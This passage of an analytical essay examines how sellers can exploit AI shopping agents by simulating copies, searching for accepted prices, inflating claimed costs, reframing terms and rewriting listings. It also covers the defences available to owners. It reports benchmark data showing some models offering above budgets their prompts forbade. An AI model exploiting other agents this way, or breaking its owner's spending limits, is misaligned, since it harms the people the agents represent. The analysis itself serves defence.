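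The agent also needs to make overcharging clearly less profitable than asking a fair price. If the seller expected to earn $30 at every price, it would have no reason to choose $70 over $99. A seller who estimates the rule by testing copies may not notice a very small penalty. Suppose the agent accepts $90 with 58% probability, so the seller earns an average of $29 by asking that price. A seller who tests $90 on 50 copies will see more than 30 acceptances about a third of the time, and wrongly conclude that $90 is the better price. If the agent accepts $90 only half the time, the seller makes this mistake about 6% of the time.

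A seller without copies may not know how likely an agent is to accept a poor offer. In Yudkowsky's example, scaled to the $60 surplus, most agents are firm and accept $82 with 70% probability, which gives the seller $29.40 on average. A few "doves" accept it with 90% probability, which gives the seller $37.80. If more than one agent in 14 is a dove, the seller earns most by asking everyone for $82. A seller with copies can tell the two kinds of agent apart and charge the firm ones $70, so a firm agent is better off here when the seller can read it.

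### When the seller changes what the agent believes

The fair price depends on the agent's estimate of the seller's cost. If the true cost is $40 but the seller convinces the agent that it is $60, the surplus appears to be $40 and the fair price rises to $80. The seller then gains $40 and the buyer only $20. Every dollar added to the estimated cost raises the fair price by 50 cents. The seller can therefore search for the invoice or hard-luck story that most raises a copy's estimate of the cost, instead of the highest price that a copy accepts.

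An agent that guesses the seller's cost too low can do even worse. Suppose it thinks the cost is $20 and treats $60 as fair. Its rule then accepts $99 with probability 40/79, or about 51%. The seller, whose true cost is $40, would earn $20 by asking $60 but expects about $30 by asking $99, so it asks $99. The buyer then expects to gain about 50 cents.

If sellers' costs are spread evenly from $0 to $80, an agent that assumes the average cost of $40 runs into this problem half the time. Sellers with lower costs ask $70, and sellers with higher costs ask $99. The buyer gains $15.25 on average, compared with $26.25 from a fixed threshold of $70.

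Refusing more often reduces the damage. If the agent refuses often enough to lower the seller's apparent expected gain by 40 cents for every dollar above the fair price, the seller gains nothing by overcharging, even when the agent has underestimated the cost by $10. But a seller who honestly believes the fair price is $76 then makes the sale 77% of the time instead of 83%. People seem to be harsher. Yudkowsky estimates that human responders cut the proposer's expected gain by around 80 cents for each dollar missing from the offer.

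The agent also has to consider the seller's alternatives, as the 2013 post warns. A seller who could sell to another customer for $65 gains only $5 by selling to the agent for $70, whatever the item originally cost. The seller may find it easier to invent such a customer than to forge an invoice.

These claims can't change a threshold that doesn't depend on what the seller says about cost, but the buyer then loses deals with sellers whose costs really are high. Evidence could recover some of those deals. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observes that it is easier to prove something true than something false, and that a firm can prove its costs by opening its audited books. Suppose the agent normally pays up to $50. If it also agrees to pay one dollar above cost to any seller who proves a cost higher than $50, the buyer's expected gain rises from $31.25 to $44. This depends on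 the proof being reliable, and a seller could raise its documented costs by buying its stock from a sister company at an inflated price.

### Asking again

Random refusal also fails if the seller can try again. A seller who asks for $90 up to twice, with a new random draw each time, makes the sale 84% of the time and earns an average of $42. With up to five attempts, the chance of a sale is 99%.

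If the agent remembers its first draw, the seller gains nothing by repeating the price but can still lower it. The seller asks $90 and, if the agent refuses, asks $70, which the agent always accepts. The seller's expected gain is 60% of $50 plus 40% of $30, which is again $42. To keep that gain at $30, the agent has to treat its first refusal as final and turn down even $70 afterwards. The memory must also persist after the conversation ends, because an owner who sends a fresh agent back to the same shop gives the seller another draw.

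The rule also requires a draw that the seller can't predict, and the seller may want proof that the agent drew at random. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author told an employer the chances of staying in the job after each possible performance rating, and offered to supply a hash of the random seed. A hash is a kind of digital fingerprint, which would have let the employer check later that the seed hadn't been changed.

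A fixed threshold is simpler, since a counterparty that proposes $90 ten times is refused ten times. A language model told to refuse $90 may be less consistent. If it refuses 95% of the time and considers each attempt independently, it has about a 40% chance of accepting at least once in ten attempts.

### Making a refusal stick

Schelling explains why a bargainer might want to give up the freedom to accept poor offers. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Announcing this limit will not convince a seller who knows the house is worth more to the buyer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave the buyer $2,000 worse off than not buying, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

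The seller can try to undo the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it and threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that buying them all off would cost too much. An owner who can change an agent's instructions during the sale is in a similar position to the third party, because the seller can go to the owner and argue for an exception.

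Using an agent can strengthen a commitment if the agent's instructions are hard to change and the other side can see this. In Schelling's example, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller doesn't know about this limit, the buyer gains nothing from giving up flexibility.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested binding commitments with 288 people. In each of 16 rounds, participants were paired with a new partner to divide €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing, so a pair gained €10 in total by agreeing. In some sessions, responders first committed to refuse anything below an amount they chose, which the proposer saw.

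In theory, responders should have demanded €10, but none did. They committed to about €6.45 on average, and the most common choice was half of the €12.

Even these modest commitments helped responders. By the last round, they earned about €2.30 more when only they could commit than in an ordinary ultimatum game. Agreement was 21 percentage points more likely, and proposers' earnings did not differ significantly, so the responders' extra money came mostly from deals that would otherwise have failed. This is good evidence for publishing a moderate threshold such as $70, but little evidence of how people would react to a demand for nearly the whole surplus.

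Whether the responder can back down also matters. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders set a minimum and chose how much they would pay if they accepted less. Proposers conceded more when this cost was high enough to make backing down not worthwhile, but responders often set it lower than that.

### A prompt to be stubborn

Telling a language model to be stubborn is much easier than binding it to a rule. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the negotiator is the seller. Telling the seller to refuse almost every offer cut the trained buyer's reward from 0.77 to 0.12, but the seller also lost many sales.

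The table shows how often each buyer reached a deal, and how often it offered more than its budget, which its prompt forbade.

| Buyer | Deals, ordinary seller | Deals, stubborn seller | Over budget, ordinary seller | Over budget, stubborn seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 30B | 92.0% | 40.0% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 91.8% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2 with reasoning | 91.2% | 8.0% | 0.2% | 4.9% |
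| DeepSeek V3.1 with reasoning | 91.8% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 30B before training | 73.4% | 0.8% | 10.4% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.8% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 52.0% |

The seller's share of the surplus is roughly the deal rate minus the buyer's share. Against the trained buyer, stubbornness raised the seller's share from about 15% to 27%, or from $9 to $16 on a $60 surplus, even though more than half of the sales failed. Against GPT-5.4, it cut the seller's share from about 52% to at most 7%, because almost no deals closed. If every buyer were like one of these two, a seller would gain from stubbornness only if at least about four in five were the trained kind.

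When the seller changed only its tone, insulting the trained buyer raised the seller's share to about 23%, while begging for a higher price lowered it to about 7%.

These results understate what a well-designed rule could do. The instruction gave no price at which the seller would agree, so a buyer had no definite target, and the trained buyer had practised only against the ordinary seller. A buyer who knew that the seller would always accept half the surplus and refuse anything less could have made that offer and closed the deal. But a buyer that had practised against the stubborn version might have found ways to wear it down.

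A limit set in the prompt can fail. Llama 3.3 offered more than its budget in about half of its negotiations with the stubborn seller. GPT-5.4 never did, so a written limit may hold well in a strong model, at least against this kind of pressure. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which covers privacy and consent as well as price, found that prompted agents represented their owners faithfully in 6% to 75% of scenarios, depending on the model. A rule-based agent that used only the observable state of the negotiation did so in 92%.

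A counterparty might get a poor offer accepted by reinterpreting the agent's rule rather than pushing the agent to break it. Schelling describes bargainers who persuade an opponent that a concession is consistent with an earlier commitment, or who add new terms to make the comparison unclear. A seller could ask $70 for the item and $25 for handling, then argue that the $70 price is within the agent's threshold. If the seller runs copies of the agent, it can test many versions of this argument on them first. The owner can block this particular argument by applying the threshold to the total payment, but a shorter warranty or a cheaper model of the item is harder to express as a single number.

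## Counterparties that commit first or decline to run the copy

A buyer that refuses every price above $41 earns $59 only if the seller reads that rule and then asks for $41. The seller can avoid selling at $41 by setting a price before looking at the agent, by never running a copy, or by refusing to deal with agents that hold out for a low price.

### Fixing the price first

Suppose the seller publishes a price of $99 and makes it too costly to change, for example by promising every earlier customer a refund if it ever charges less.

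| | Seller asks the most the agent accepts | Seller has fixed $99 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent accepts up to $99** | Price $99: buyer gains $1, seller $59 | Price $99: buyer gains $1, seller $59 |
| **Agent accepts up to $41** | Price $41: buyer gains $59, seller $1 | No sale |

Against either of these agents, the seller gains nothing by fixing the price. Fixing it helps the seller only if the owner finds out before choosing the agent's rule, because an owner who knows the price can't change does best to accept $99. If the seller has fixed $99 and the developer has already trained the $41 rule into the model, neither can adapt, so there is no deal and they lose the $60 surplus.

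Both sides may still think the risk worth taking. The $41 rule earns an owner more on average than accepting $99 if more than one seller in 59 adapts to it. When every agent has the $41 rule, a seller who fixes $99 earns more on average than one who settles for $41 if more than one owner in 59 relaxes the rule for a seller whose price can't move. If everyone counts on the other side to give way, nobody does, and no sale takes place.

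### Never running the copy

In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev described a game in which the better predictor does worse. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the dollar amount they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. One player is a human, and the other is a program that can simulate the human perfectly and follows updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT.

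The human can't simulate the program but has heard that it is a powerful predictor, and so writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls this result uncomfortable, since greater predictive power seems to harm the agent that has it.

The human only needs to know that the program will predict the number and adapt to it. Writing 9 earns nothing against a program that always writes 5, while writing 5 earns $5 from either program. So 9 is the better choice only if the chance of facing the program that adapts is above 5/9, or about 56%.

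A seller who runs a copy and best-responds to it is in the program's position. Writing 9 corresponds to a buyer's agent that refuses to pay more than $46, which leaves its owner $54 of the $60 and the seller $6. The seller would earn more by not running a copy, provided the owner knew this in advance. If the seller instead asks everyone for $70, the $46 limit earns the owner nothing and a $70 limit earns $30. The owner therefore chooses the $70 limit, and the seller also earns $30.

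But owners can't see whether a seller has run an open-weight model in private. A seller can convince them that it doesn't run the model, then run it anyway and charge $99 to any agent that would accept that price. A firm $70 threshold protects the owner because the agent will reject any higher price, even if the seller has run a copy.

The seller also has to ignore what it learns in other ways. If it lowers its price after losing sales to stubborn agents, it is still responding to their rule, only more slowly.

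### Turning stubborn agents away

A seller who finds the $41 rule in a copy can refuse to deal with the agent, which costs the seller $1 and the owner $59. In a single sale, a best-responding seller would take the $1. But a seller with many customers does better by refusing if more than one in 30 of the owners turned away return with an agent that accepts $70. A seller with only one item left and another customer willing to pay $70 loses nothing by refusing.

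Sellers have much less reason to do this under a moderate rule. Turning away an agent that pays up to $70 costs the seller $30, so it pays only if more than about 51% of those owners come back and accept $99.

The seller could also refuse every agent that runs a particular model. It would lose some good customers, since some owners will have told their agents to be generous. Those owners would have a reason to switch to another model, so a developer that trains its model to hold out for nearly the whole surplus may lose business too.

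### Commitment races

If committing first gives an advantage, each side wants to commit early, before it has learned much about the other. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent makes a threat if it expects the other side to give in, and gives in to a threat it can't change.

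In such a race, who knows about each commitment matters more than when it was made. A seller's year-old $99 policy has no effect on an agent whose developer never heard of it. Both sides would benefit from learning and thinking more before they commit, but each fears that the other will use the time to commit first.

In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each change their own code to resist and punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

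The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the running example, both give a price of $70. If the seller can't charge more than a list price of $85, the Nash price is still $70, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky price falls to about $65.71, because the seller could now gain at most $45 while the buyer could still gain up to $60. A seller committed to the first standard and a buyer's agent committed to the second would then lose the sale over a difference of $4.29.

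Kokotajlo doesn't expect disasters to be the usual result, and thinks concern for reputation will restrain threats when the stakes are low. Shopping agents seem to be a mild case, since a failed sale here wastes $60 and a developer can relax a rule that loses too many deals. Kokotajlo worries mainly about powerful systems that can bind themselves permanently by altering their own code.

### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

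Capable agents might make it pointless to commit first. Under Yudkowsky's scheme of random refusals, a buyer that considers $70 fair accepts a price of $99 with a probability just under 51%. The seller's expected profit is then slightly less than $30, however early it committed to $99.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that agents also don't need to hurry. An agent only has to settle its demand before it simulates the other side, and it can think for as long as it likes before then. If the two demands overlap slightly, measured penalties keep the damage small.

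In the post's example, two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so demands that exceed the pie by two points waste 6% of it. A buyer and seller could lose the same share by letting 6% of their deals fail, which would leave each side with an average of $28.20 instead of $30.

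The post's author later reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent seems to lose nothing by giving in to a counterparty that committed without knowing the agent would give in, because this policy can't have encouraged the commitment. The owner even earns $1 from a seller who blindly fixed a price of $99. But if most agents give in this way, sellers who commit blindly earn $59, so committing early is profitable again.

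A commenter had already given a different reason to expect fair outcomes. If many sellers fix unfair prices and hide their reasons, agents will learn to suspect fixed prices in general and refuse them, which makes the tactic unprofitable. When reporting the flaw, the author acknowledged that this explanation might be better, but was less certain that races end fairly.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that commitments can clash even when agents read each other's code. For example, two people send AI assistants to agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, neither person gains anything.

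Each person expects the other's program to demand the slot its owner prefers but to give way to a program that never compromises. So each submits one that never compromises, and the meeting doesn't happen. Both chose sensibly given those beliefs, but they had to choose before either program could read the other.

Random refusal has the same weakness. It discourages a seller from charging more than the agent considers fair, but the seller may have committed to penalising agents that refuse a price the seller considers fair. Capable agents have good reason to make moderate demands and keep their penalties small, but their demands may still be incompatible.

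### Programs that read each other

Some proposals rely on each side's ability to examine the other. In a program game, each owner submits a program that reads the other's code before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a program equilibrium, which goes back to Tennenholtz (2004). Two programs form one if neither owner could gain by submitting a different program.

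For example, the buyer and seller could both submit a program that trades at $70 only if the other side's program is identical. Each gains $30, and an owner who submits anything else gets nothing. But the same program with a price of $95 is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't determine the price. Two programs that differ only in the name of a variable would fail to trade.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removed the need for identical code. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents two FairBots from waiting for each other forever. Under the theorem, a suitable formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The FairBots' code makes "both cooperate" such a statement, so each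 finds the proof and cooperates.

If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. This guarantee is less useful in a sale, where the two sides can cooperate at any price between $40 and $100 and disagree about which one.

Proofs of this kind suit short programs better than a model with billions of weights, but a language model can write a short program to bargain on its behalf. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models play by submitting readable programs, and found cooperative, payoff-maximising and deceptive strategies among the programs.

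DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can renegotiate. Each program computes the default outcome. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs suggest the same improvement, they carry it out. In the meeting example, they could switch to slot 3.

Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, a player never expects to lose by being willing to renegotiate up to a minimum level. This level is the lowest payoff the player gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, this willingness secures each person a payoff of 1. In the running example it secures no gain for either side, because prices of $40 and $100 are both efficient, and each leaves one side with no gain.

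### Bargaining with different ideas of fairness

*Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, turns Yudkowsky's earlier idea about fairness into a general procedure. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure keeps the outcomes that are in every player's set, then picks one where no player could do better under another remaining outcome without some other player doing worse.

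Suppose the buyer's agent thinks the buyer should gain $36 and the seller $24, while the seller thinks the reverse. Each side lets the other have up to $24, less 10 cents for every dollar by which its own gain falls short of $36. If both end up with *x* dollars, then

*x* = 24 − 0.1(36 − *x*),

which gives *x* = $22.67. They can reach this result by trading at $70 about 76% of the time. With fixed thresholds at the prices they consider fair, $64 and $76, they would never trade.

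The post proves that an outcome acceptable to everyone exists if the players' sets meet certain conditions. Roughly, whatever the others do, each player must have some response that leaves it unexploited, and these responses must not change abruptly when the others' actions change slightly. The procedure may still waste part of the surplus, as it does here, and if several outcomes qualify, it chooses among them arbitrarily. It also assumes that the players can access everyone's actions through something like a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that themselves consult it.

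### Simulations that both sides watch

In recursive joint simulation, the nested arrangement described earlier, both agents watch a simulation of themselves before they act, and the simulated agents do the same. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to repeating the negotiation indefinitely. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real decision comes last.

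If there is a 1% chance at each level that no further simulation runs, an agent knows how many simulations it has watched but should assign only a 1% probability to its own decision being the real one. Suppose the seller's agent at the next level asks $70 after seeing the buyer's agent refuse $99, and $99 after seeing it accept. Refusing $99 then earns the buyer's agent's owner $29.70 on average, while accepting earns $1, so even an agent that follows CDT refuses.

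As in ordinary repeated games, many outcomes are possible, including unfair ones. If the chance of another simulation is high enough, prices of $95 and $70 can both be equilibria. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to take part only if they gain from it. This would rule out results worse than their usual ones but wouldn't ensure an equal split.

The agents must also be unable to tell simulation from reality. This is easy if a trusted third party runs two simple programs on one computer. It is much harder if the agents can check bank accounts, because the third party would have to build a convincing replica of the bank's system.

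### What a one-sided copy leaves out

A firm that privately runs copies of someone else's agent doesn't offer the transparency these proposals need. Program equilibrium and renegotiation require the buyer's agent to read the seller's program. The fairness procedure requires access to both sides' actions, and recursive joint simulation requires both agents to watch the same simulations.

Duclaux and colleagues model separately what each side can see, so their framework can describe this imbalance. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. But a player that learns nothing about its opponent's program can't make its cooperation depend on that program. The buyer's agent sees only a price of $95, so it can't agree to pay more on condition that the seller's program is fair.

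The owner can still use a fixed threshold or random refusals. Both work when only the seller can see the other side's rule, as long as the seller responds to what it finds. The owner could also offer a higher price to sellers who disclose their pricing program, but would need some assurance that the disclosed program is the one that sets the price.

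## Protections that do not depend on how the agent reasons

Owners, developers and marketplaces can also limit what a seller gains from running copies of the agent by restricting what the agent may pay, hiding information from it, or changing how the sale works. The examples use the same buyer, with a $100 limit, and the same seller, with a $40 cost.

### A stricter limit in ordinary code

An owner willing to pay $100 can tell the agent that its limit is $70 and set the payment software to block anything higher. The agent can't reveal the $100 figure because it doesn't have it. If the seller keeps asking for $90, a model that usually refuses may eventually agree, but the software will block the payment whatever the seller argues.

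An owner can reduce the cost of a leak by giving the agent a lower limit than the owner would really accept. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* includes a scripted seller that offers exactly the agent's limit once the agent discloses it, then holds that price. If the owner would pay $100 but tells the agent its limit is $70, an agent that discloses its limit to this seller pays $70 instead of $100. An owner can disguise urgency in the same way, by telling an agent on an urgent errand that it has plenty of time.

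The cost is lost sales. If the item costs the seller $80, the two sides could have traded at $90, but the $70 cap prevents it. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows that a sale can fail even when both owners set the same rule. Suppose the seller's software must leave the buyer 30% of the item's value, and the buyer's software insists on 30%. If the seller's software puts the value at $110 and the buyer's puts it at $100, the seller asks $77 and the buyer stops at $70. In general, a sale requires

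(1 − *η*) × *m*ₛ ≤ (1 − *σ*) × *m*ᵦ,

where *η* is the share the seller promises to leave, *σ* is the share the buyer demands, and *m*ₛ and *m*ᵦ are the two estimates of the value.

Running copies of an agent doesn't reveal a cap set in the payment software. If the copies have a $100 limit but the software caps payments at $70, a seller who tests them will ask $99 and may walk away when the payment fails. The owner can avoid this by showing the seller the cap. Xie points to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which separates a signed record of what the owner authorised from the payment itself. A signed cap of $70 would give the seller a reason to ask $70 without revealing the $100 limit.

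A seller who suspects that the owner would pay more than the agent's cap may ask $85 and urge the agent to check with the owner. If the owner approves every exception, the cap no longer limits the price. Xie recommends referring a purchase to a person only when the value at stake exceeds the cost of the delay.

### Keeping the model or its instructions private

An owner can hide the agent's prompt, fine-tune an open-weight model in private, or decline to say which model the agent uses. Each of these steps makes the seller's copies less accurate. In the experiment described earlier, giving a buyer's model extra training moved the price by about 45% of the surplus.

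Ordinary updates can have a similar effect. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where AI agents chose one of eight products laid out in two rows. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's purchases shifted substantially between products, and it favoured the top row instead of the bottom. A seller who had studied the preview would have misjudged the official release.

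An owner can also pick a model at random for each purchase. Suppose one model accepts up to $99 and another accepts up to $70. A seller who can't tell them apart earns $29.50 on average by asking $99 and $30 for certain by asking $70, so it asks $70. But the difference is only 50 cents, so even a weak clue that the agent runs the model that accepts $99 would make $99 the better price. Agents do give such clues. In the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose it about 25% of the time. A seller who thought the three models equally likely and saw an agent choose that watch would raise its estimate of the chance that the agent runs Claude from 33% to 47%.

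Secrecy has another drawback, because a firm threshold lowers the seller's price only if the seller knows about it. An owner does better to publish the threshold and hide the true limit. Private fine-tuning also takes money and skill, and the owner has to repeat it for each new base model.

### Monitoring for rehearsals

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "policy exploitation", in which an agent finds a flaw in the other side's agent and builds a strategy around it. A developer that offers its model only through an API could forbid customers from rehearsing negotiations against the model to find such flaws, and could look for accounts that simulate the same sale many times at different prices.

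Training against a copy would be fairly easy to spot, since it can take up to 184,000 replies. Bisection would be harder to spot because it takes only eight, and the seller can reword its messages or spread them over several accounts. False alarms would also be common. Suppose one account in 1,000 is rehearsing, and a detector catches 90% of those but flags 1% of the others. About 11 in 12 of the accounts it flags would then be innocent. Some would belong to owners testing their own agents. All customers would also have to accept closer inspection of their traffic.

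If the model has open weights, the seller can run it on its own machines, where the developer can't monitor anything.

### Asking several sellers

Suppose a rival can supply the same item at a cost of $50. The rival gains from any sale above $50, so the first seller has to offer a price of about $50 to be sure of winning. The buyer then gains about $50, even if every copy of the agent would have accepted $99. If the rival's cost is $90, competition brings the price down only to about $90. Collecting quotes takes time, and the protection works only if the seller believes the rival offer exists.

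A seller with copies of the buyer's agent would respond by looking for ways to win the comparison without having the lowest price. Allouah and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They recorded which products each buyer's model chose in 200 trials, shuffling the positions each time. They picked one product and gave another model that product's details and every product's share of the purchases. That model rewrote the product's description without inventing features, and the researchers repeated the 200 trials.

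The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three quarters of the combinations of model and product category, the change was not statistically significant. But one new description raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points with Gemini, and another raised a mousepad's by 21.8 with GPT-4.1. The rewriting model made only one attempt and did not test it on the buyer's model. A seller with copies of that model could test many drafts and keep the best one.

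Other features of a listing also affected the models' choices. The table shows how much more a seller could charge for each improvement without being chosen less often, according to the researchers' statistical model.

| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, not bottom row | About double | About double | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 92% | 65% | 138% |
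| Rating higher by 0.1 | About a third | 67% | About a quarter |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

Taken literally, the first row means that a seller at the top of the page could charge almost $100 and do as well as a seller at the bottom charging $50 for the same product. This probably overstates the effect, because the researchers varied prices only moderately and the agents were not told to save money. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some position bias remained.

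These models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers better. A safer method is for the agent to check which offers meet the owner's requirements and for ordinary code to pick the one with the lowest total price. The seller can still try to pass off a slightly worse product as equivalent.

### Shops that block agents

An agent can compare only the shops that allow it access. *美国AI代理购物迎来“黑五”大考* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AI shopping over Black Friday, describes Human Forward's test of 200 websites, in which about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not let AI assistants complete a purchase. Agents made only 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, so a shop that blocks them currently loses few sales.

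Policies on outside AI agents vary widely. Apetrei (2026) reports in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* that Amazon stops them from browsing as well as buying, while Shopify has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to them. Target lets agents browse in some cases, and eBay restricts some of them but denies having a blanket ban. International Business Times reports in *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) that Walmart admits approved agents within limits that the customer sets.

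Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Meta's Muse agent (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Goswami (2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*) gives a commercial reason, that retailers like Amazon want to keep human attention, which they can sell to advertisers and use to sell extra products. Agents can also cause trouble for other shoppers. Reporters used Muse to hold items in carts for hours at The RealReal, a second-hand luxury site (Yildirim, 2026, *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents*).

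Blocking the agent weakens competition for its business, whatever the motive. If a rival with a cost of $50 blocks the agent and the next cheapest rival has a cost of $80, the price can rise by about $30. A shop that blocks purchases but allows browsing still helps, because the agent can quote the shop's price and the agent's owner can buy there in person.

### Sealed bids and posted prices

A buyer can avoid haggling by asking each seller for one sealed bid and having ordinary code choose the lowest. In one version, the winner is paid the second-lowest bid. A seller's bid then determines whether it wins but not how much it is paid, so its best bid is its true cost. If two sellers have costs of $40 and $50, they bid those amounts, and the seller with the $40 cost wins and is paid $50. Copies of the buyer's agent do not help a seller choose a bid, because no language model picks the winner.

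The owner has to specify the product, delivery and warranty in advance, and enough sellers have to take part. If only one seller bids, the price in this version is the most the buyer has agreed to pay, so the seller has a reason to use copies of the agent to estimate that maximum before deciding whether to bid. Sellers could also agree among themselves to bid high.

A marketplace could instead require each seller to post one price for everyone. The seller could still use copies to choose that price, but couldn't tailor it to one owner. As in the earlier example of pricing by band, a single price helps buyers with high limits but shuts out some buyers with low limits.

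Xie treats a list price as a commitment that proves a ceiling. A weaker rule could therefore allow discounts but forbid sellers from charging more than the list price. A seller could get around it by listing the item at $150 and negotiating a different discount with each agent.

### Keeping the shopper's profile from the seller

Even a capped agent can reveal a lot about its owner through the questions it asks. Alavi and Nozari propose three ways to reduce this but did not test any of them.

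The first protection is an intermediary that turns the shopper's description into a generic request before the agent that talks to the seller sees it. For example, one agent could know that the shopper is a consultant who flies every week, and ask another to buy noise-cancelling headphones for at most $70. The second agent has much less to reveal, but can't judge whether the shopper would prefer a lighter pair. The intermediary has to remove more than financial language, because estimates still tracked the target closely when the descriptions contained none. A seller could still run copies with different generic requests and learn what each tends to imply about a buyer's limit.

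The second proposal is to present a different shopper profile in each session. This makes any one conversation a less reliable guide to the shopper, but it can also produce poor recommendations. It could also raise the price if a shopper on a tight budget is presented as an audiophile. A seller could try to link the sessions through the account or delivery address and average what it learns.

The third protection is to pool many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a particular person, which makes it harder to build up a history of any one buyer. But a seller can still infer from the current conversation that a buyer has a high limit, and ask $95. To prevent that, the pool would have to combine requests or negotiate one price for all its members, which takes time and requires members to trust whoever runs it.

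### Verifying what the seller knew or did

A seller could also offer evidence about how it set the price. Xie distinguishes signal evidence, which proves what information the seller had about the item's value to the buyer, from execution evidence, which proves that the price came from a rule the seller had committed to.

Execution evidence can stop a seller from promising a moderate pricing rule and then secretly using a greedier one. In one of Xie's numerical examples, with the amounts scaled up here, the item is worth either $50 or $150 to the buyer. Without proof, the seller prices freely and the buyer's software demands 25% of the estimated value, so some worthwhile sales fail. With proof, the seller adopts a restrained rule and the buyer's software demands only 5%. The seller's payoff rises from about $43 to $55 before the cost of the proof, and the buyer's rises from about $12 to $28.

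This is a theoretical example with no market data, and the buyer's policy changes only if the stricter rule costs the buyer between about $11.00 and $11.39 to run. Outside that narrow range, proof still makes the seller more restrained, but the buyer uses the same rule with or without it.

A seller with copies of the buyer's model can get around execution evidence. It could test thousands of offers on the copies, write the most profitable price into its rule, and then truthfully prove that the rule set the price. Ruling this out would require evidence about how the seller developed the rule, which is much harder to provide. Gaps in the evidence also compound. Xie's benchmark multiplies the coverage of what the seller authorised, what data it used, and whether the stated code ran, so if each proof covers 90% of what matters, together they cover only 73%.

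Signal evidence can help the seller charge more. Suppose the item is equally likely to be worth $50 or $150 to the buyer. The buyer's agent has a signal that the value is $50, and such signals are right 72% of the time. The agent estimates the value at $78 and, because it has to keep 20% of that value, accepts prices up to about $62. The seller then proves that it has a signal pointing to $150 that is right 78% of the time. The agent raises its estimate to $108 and now accepts prices up to about $86.

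The proof has raised the price by $24 if the seller would otherwise have settled for $62, but if the seller would have insisted on $86, the sale would have failed without it. A seller with copies of the agent could also find out which true evidence raises its estimate most, and show only that.

Xie concludes that sellers may offer too little verification when it mainly saves buyers the trouble of checking, because sellers then have little reason to pay for it. They may offer too much when it gets buyers to accept higher prices.

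### Running the search on one's own agent

An owner can run the counterparty's search first, and with a better copy, because the owner has the agent's real prompt, memory and tools. The owner can start with single prices, then search whole conversations for messages that win concessions, and finally test the best offers on fresh runs of the agent. The result is the price a seller with an exact copy could expect to get.

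Suppose that in testing the agent always accepts $70, but accepts $80 in only 95% of runs and $90 in 70%. The seller's best price is then $80, which gives the owner an average gain of $19. If the owner adds a $70 cap in code and shows it to sellers, the best price falls to $70 and the owner gains $30.

The owner can also test the agent against two sets of offers, one tuned on the agent and one tuned on a different model. The experiments described earlier did not include this comparison. If the offers tuned on the agent earn the seller much more, the agent has weaknesses that a seller could find only with a copy or long experience.

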